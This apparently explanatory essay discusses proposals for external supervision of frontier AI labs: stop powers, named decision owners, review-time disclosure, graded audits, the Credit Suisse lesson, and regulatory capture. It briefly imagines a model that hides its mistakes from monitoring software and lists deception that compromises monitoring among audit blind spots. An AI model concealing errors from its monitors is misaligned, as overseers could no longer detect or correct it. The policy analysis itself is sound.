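Sacks had told the companies to slow down on their own if they were frightened. Anthropic's wait and OpenAI's pause show that they can do so to a small extent, but their rivals did not stop. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and one of its managers had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI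 and Anthropic also kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown.

A state could act without the president. The panel that advised Governor Newsom in November recommended giving California the power to cap recursive self-improvement, and a compulsory wait would be one way to impose a cap. Most of the leading American laboratories are based in California, so a state law could cover much of the industry. But companies might move their research elsewhere, and the Trump administration would probably challenge the law in court.

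## Outside supervisors with the power to stop a company

An embedded evaluator can tell the public that a company is breaking its promises, but cannot make it stop. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving outsiders that power. They ask who controls the speed of AI development, and leave open how fast it should be. Their definition of control requires identifiable people who can notice a serious problem, challenge a decision, and halt it in time to make a difference, and who must answer for failing to do so.

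One proposal has three measures: a named person responsible for each consequential decision, a supervisor who can stop certain actions, and published figures for how long a system takes to build and to check. A laboratory could start alone by publishing its decision records, its build and checking times, and a list of who holds which powers. Giving a supervisor the power to stop actions would require a contract with an outside body, and eventually a law.

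### A name on each decision

By the time a company decides whether to release a model, its staff have already chosen how to train it, which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. The first measure would cover these earlier decisions too. Staff would record each decision before anyone acted on it. The supervisor would see the full records. The public would see a summary that named the person who decided but not the people who objected, so that junior employees could object safely.

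The company would also keep a register of its AI agents, because an agent can go on following an instruction long after the person who gave it has changed jobs. Each agent would have a named owner, a stated purpose, only the permissions it needed for that purpose, and an expiry date.

Naming the people responsible for decisions can make them too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite surgeons who keep their published death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. Reviewers would therefore judge how someone made a decision rather than how it turned out, checking whether the person disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing. This is fairer, but people may learn to write records that look careful. Naming one person can also mislead if a failure resulted from dozens of small decisions by different people.

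### What a bank supervisor has and an evaluator lacks

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR's researchers received company laptops, office space and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic can ask them to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, and the researchers can say publicly whether they think a removal was justified.

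Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that bank supervisors have three further advantages. Their funding comes from the state or a levy on all banks, so no bank can stop paying a supervisor who displeases it. They can escalate from questions to warnings to orders. They can also intervene, for example by blocking a dividend or making a bank raise more capital.

An AI supervisor would be paid from a pooled fund. It would raise a concern with a named senior person at the company, then with the board, then with an independent body, with a time limit at each step. If that failed, it could stop the company from starting a training run above a set amount of compute, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. The person with this power would not report to the chief executive. Only the independent body could extend an emergency stop, and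 the company could appeal quickly.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) discussed an authority that could fine developers and revoke their licences, as financial regulators can. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe* (2024), a developer would need approval before training a frontier model and again before deploying it. Requiring approval matters most when the regulator is overworked, because the developer has to wait for a decision instead of carrying on until the regulator stops it.

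Powers short of a full halt matter because halting all of a company's training is expensive. Suppose a supervisor thinks a test of AI agents has a 5 per cent chance of causing $10 billion in damage, an expected loss of $500 million. Halting all the company's training would cost $1 billion. Cutting the agents off from the internet would cost $20 million and prevent $400 million of the expected loss. The supervisor should therefore order the cutoff, but would have good reason to do nothing if a full halt were its only power.

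### Credit Suisse

Supervisors may also fail to use their powers. UBS took over the Swiss bank Credit Suisse in March 2023, after customers had withdrawn so much money that it risked immediate insolvency. The Swiss regulator, FINMA (2023), blamed years of scandals and management errors. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the collapse as a warning, because FINMA had been concerned about the bank for years but never used its strongest power.

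According to Global Relay's *Swiss regulator calls for more powers after Credit Suisse collapse*, FINMA opened 43 preliminary investigations into Credit Suisse between 2012 and the rescue, issued nine reprimands, and brought 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank and three against individuals. From 2018 to 2022, it carried out 108 inspections at the bank and found 382 problems that needed fixing. An inquiry by the Swiss Parliament (2024) found that the bank's leaders had defied numerous interventions.

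Swissinfo reported that FINMA said it had gone to the limits of its legal powers. A commentator for CDBF, a Swiss banking-law site, thought this sounded like "a terrible admission of powerlessness". FINMA (2024) later said that, unlike regulators abroad, it had lacked the power to impose fines, a system for holding individual managers responsible, and the ability to intervene earlier.

But in 2017 it had also loosened a rule it did control, by giving Credit Suisse relief from capital requirements, which set how much of its own money a bank must have to absorb losses. Bloomberg Law's *Swiss Bank Watchdog Blundered on Credit Suisse, Report Finds* (2024) says the inquiry concluded that this relief hid the bank's true condition and delayed corrective measures. Without it, the bank would have breached its minimum requirements in 2022, according to *Swiss report fingers Finma on Credit Suisse capital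 ratio*. Politicians were not pressing for action either. In December 2022 the finance minister, Ueli Maurer, said on television that people should leave the bank alone "for a year or two", Daily Sabah reports.

The case therefore supports giving supervisors a fuller range of sanctions at least as much as it supports making the most severe one stronger. The bank's leaders ignored FINMA's reprimands, FINMA could not fine them, and a drastic order might have started the panic it was meant to prevent. A supervisor would face a similar problem if it had to halt the main project of an AI company worth a trillion dollars. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require supervisors to record their decisions not to act and submit them for review. Such a rule would have made FINMA explain its caution while there was still time to question it.

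### Time to build and time to check

The third measure would show whether a supervisor could act in time. For each new generation of models, the laboratory would publish how long it took from the start of training until the model was ready for release, and how long an independent team needed to review it. The independent body would decide beforehand what the review had to cover.

Suppose a company builds a model in four months and starts the next one immediately, while a review takes six months. When the review of the first model ends in month 10, the company has already finished a second model and is halfway through a third. If one team reviews the models in turn, after two years it will have completed three reviews, while the company will have built six models.

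Rosenbacke and colleagues are more concerned about what they call review debt than about this gap. A company builds up review debt when it trains or releases a new model before anyone has properly assessed important incidents, new abilities or unanswered questions from the previous one. For example, the reviewers might find in month 7 that the first model hides its mistakes from the software monitoring it, when the company has already been training the second model with the same methods for three months. If the company carries on without learning why the first model does this, its review debt grows.

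Review debt does not depend only on the two figures. A company could check a model in one month, ignore the results and still build up debt. It could also take six months but answer the urgent questions first. The authors therefore do not treat any particular gap as dangerous. They ask each laboratory to publish a rule in advance about what reviewers must finish before the company takes the next step. In the example, the choice of rule determines how much accountability slows development:

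| What has to wait | Effect on the company |
|---|---|
| Nothing, but the company publishes both figures | A new model every 4 months |
| Each release, until that model's review ends, with several review teams | A release every 4 months, but each one 6 months later |
| Each release, until that model's review ends, with one review team | A release every 6 months |
| The next training run, until reviewers answer the urgent questions, which takes 1 month | A new model every 5 months |
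| The next training run, until the whole review ends | A new model every 10 months |

Under the last rule, the company would build three models in two years instead of six. It would slow down because it had to answer for each model before starting the next, even though nobody had directly limited its pace. If better tools cut the review to one month, the company could build a model every five months under the same rule.

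That gives the company a reason to improve its tools for checking models, but also a reason to make the review easier. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to manipulate both figures as soon as they matter. They warn that a company might start the building clock late, which could hide a training run that should have waited for a review. But a late start would also make the gap between building and checking look larger. A company that wanted to look careful would more likely start the clock early. It could count two months of preparation as building time, which would make both figures in the example six months without speeding up the checking. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the independent body to define what counts as a complete review, and the supervisor to keep the original logs and time each stage of building separately. Even accurate figures would not show that a review was done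 well.

### Graded audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a different form of outside scrutiny, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Outsiders have more reason to trust an audit at a higher level, because the auditors see more and rely less on what the company tells them.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
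|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | One system, some internal documents and key staff | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Several systems, samples of logs, records of decisions and staff in many departments | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, and any process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
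| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for all frontier developers and, soon, AAL-2 for the leading ones. They thought that if significant investment began soon, AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027.

They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of its best-known product could still miss a more dangerous model that only its staff use. A certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level when the company changed something important, so the company could not use a favourable report on an old version to vouch for a new one.

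None of the four levels gives an auditor the power to stop a company. A public oversight body could revoke the accreditation of a careless auditor, but a company that failed its audit would suffer only if others acted on the result. Governments could refuse to buy its models, for example, or insurers could refuse to cover them. That would put pressure on a company that sells to hospitals and defence ministries, but little on one that keeps its most capable model for its own research.

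The two proposals would work better together, because a supervisor with the power to stop a company also needs reliable information. At AAL-1, auditors largely believe what the company tells them, so a supervisor would learn of a secret training run only by luck. AAL-3 is the first level at which auditors would review major training runs and releases as they happened, early enough for the supervisor to stop them. Brundage and colleagues considered that level very difficult to reach in early 2026, so a supervisor appointed soon would rely on weaker evidence.

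### Capture, open models and the lack of a trial

A supervisor can come to serve the company it oversees. Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars from the energy company Enron while approving its accounts, and both firms collapsed. A pooled fund prevents one laboratory from punishing its own supervisor, but all the laboratories that pay into it may prefer a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited companies to pay for AAL-3 audits. They estimate that only a few hundred people specialise in outside safety assessments of frontier AI, so many supervisors would probably have worked for a laboratory or hope to. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest fixed terms and a waiting period before a supervisor can join a laboratory, but accept that these would only reduce supervisors' dependence on laboratories.

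If a stop threatened years of work, the company might also try to escape the contract by withdrawing, restructuring, or moving the work abroad. Investors, insurers and cloud providers could make supervision a condition of doing business, but Rosenbacke and colleagues think only a law would bind a company determined to avoid supervision. To protect the first laboratory that signs, they would have the stops on training and release take effect only after a set number of rivals had also signed.

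The law would also have to say when a supervisor may use its power. Zvi Mowshowitz reports Nathan Calvin's complaint that a draft bill Anthropic gave to Congress seemed to set "an enormously high bar" for the government to block a model. A supervisor that needed near-certain evidence of disaster before acting would have little more power than an evaluator.

Supervision is hardest when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then run a copy and no single company's supervisor could stop them all. The developer could still publish its decision records and both figures, but a supervisor could stop the model only before its release. Developers who never signed the contract would have no supervisor even then. Brundage and colleagues designed their audits mainly for models whose weights remain private.

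Rosenbacke and colleagues report no trial of their measures. They list fifty older safeguards, from juries to aircraft flight recorders, and say that almost all began as a single rule. But they chose the examples to illustrate their principles, and people remember the rules that survived better than the ones that failed. They acknowledge that the examples are not evidence that such arrangements would work for AI. Three of the authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions in the way they recommend.

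A laboratory could run a small trial without a new law. It could let an outside team order an unannounced halt to a minor training run, then publish how long its staff took to obey and whether anyone tried to overrule the order. Rosenbacke and colleagues would accept such a test as evidence that a power to stop exists, if independent observers watched it. The trial would not show whether the laboratory would obey an order that threatened its most valuable model.
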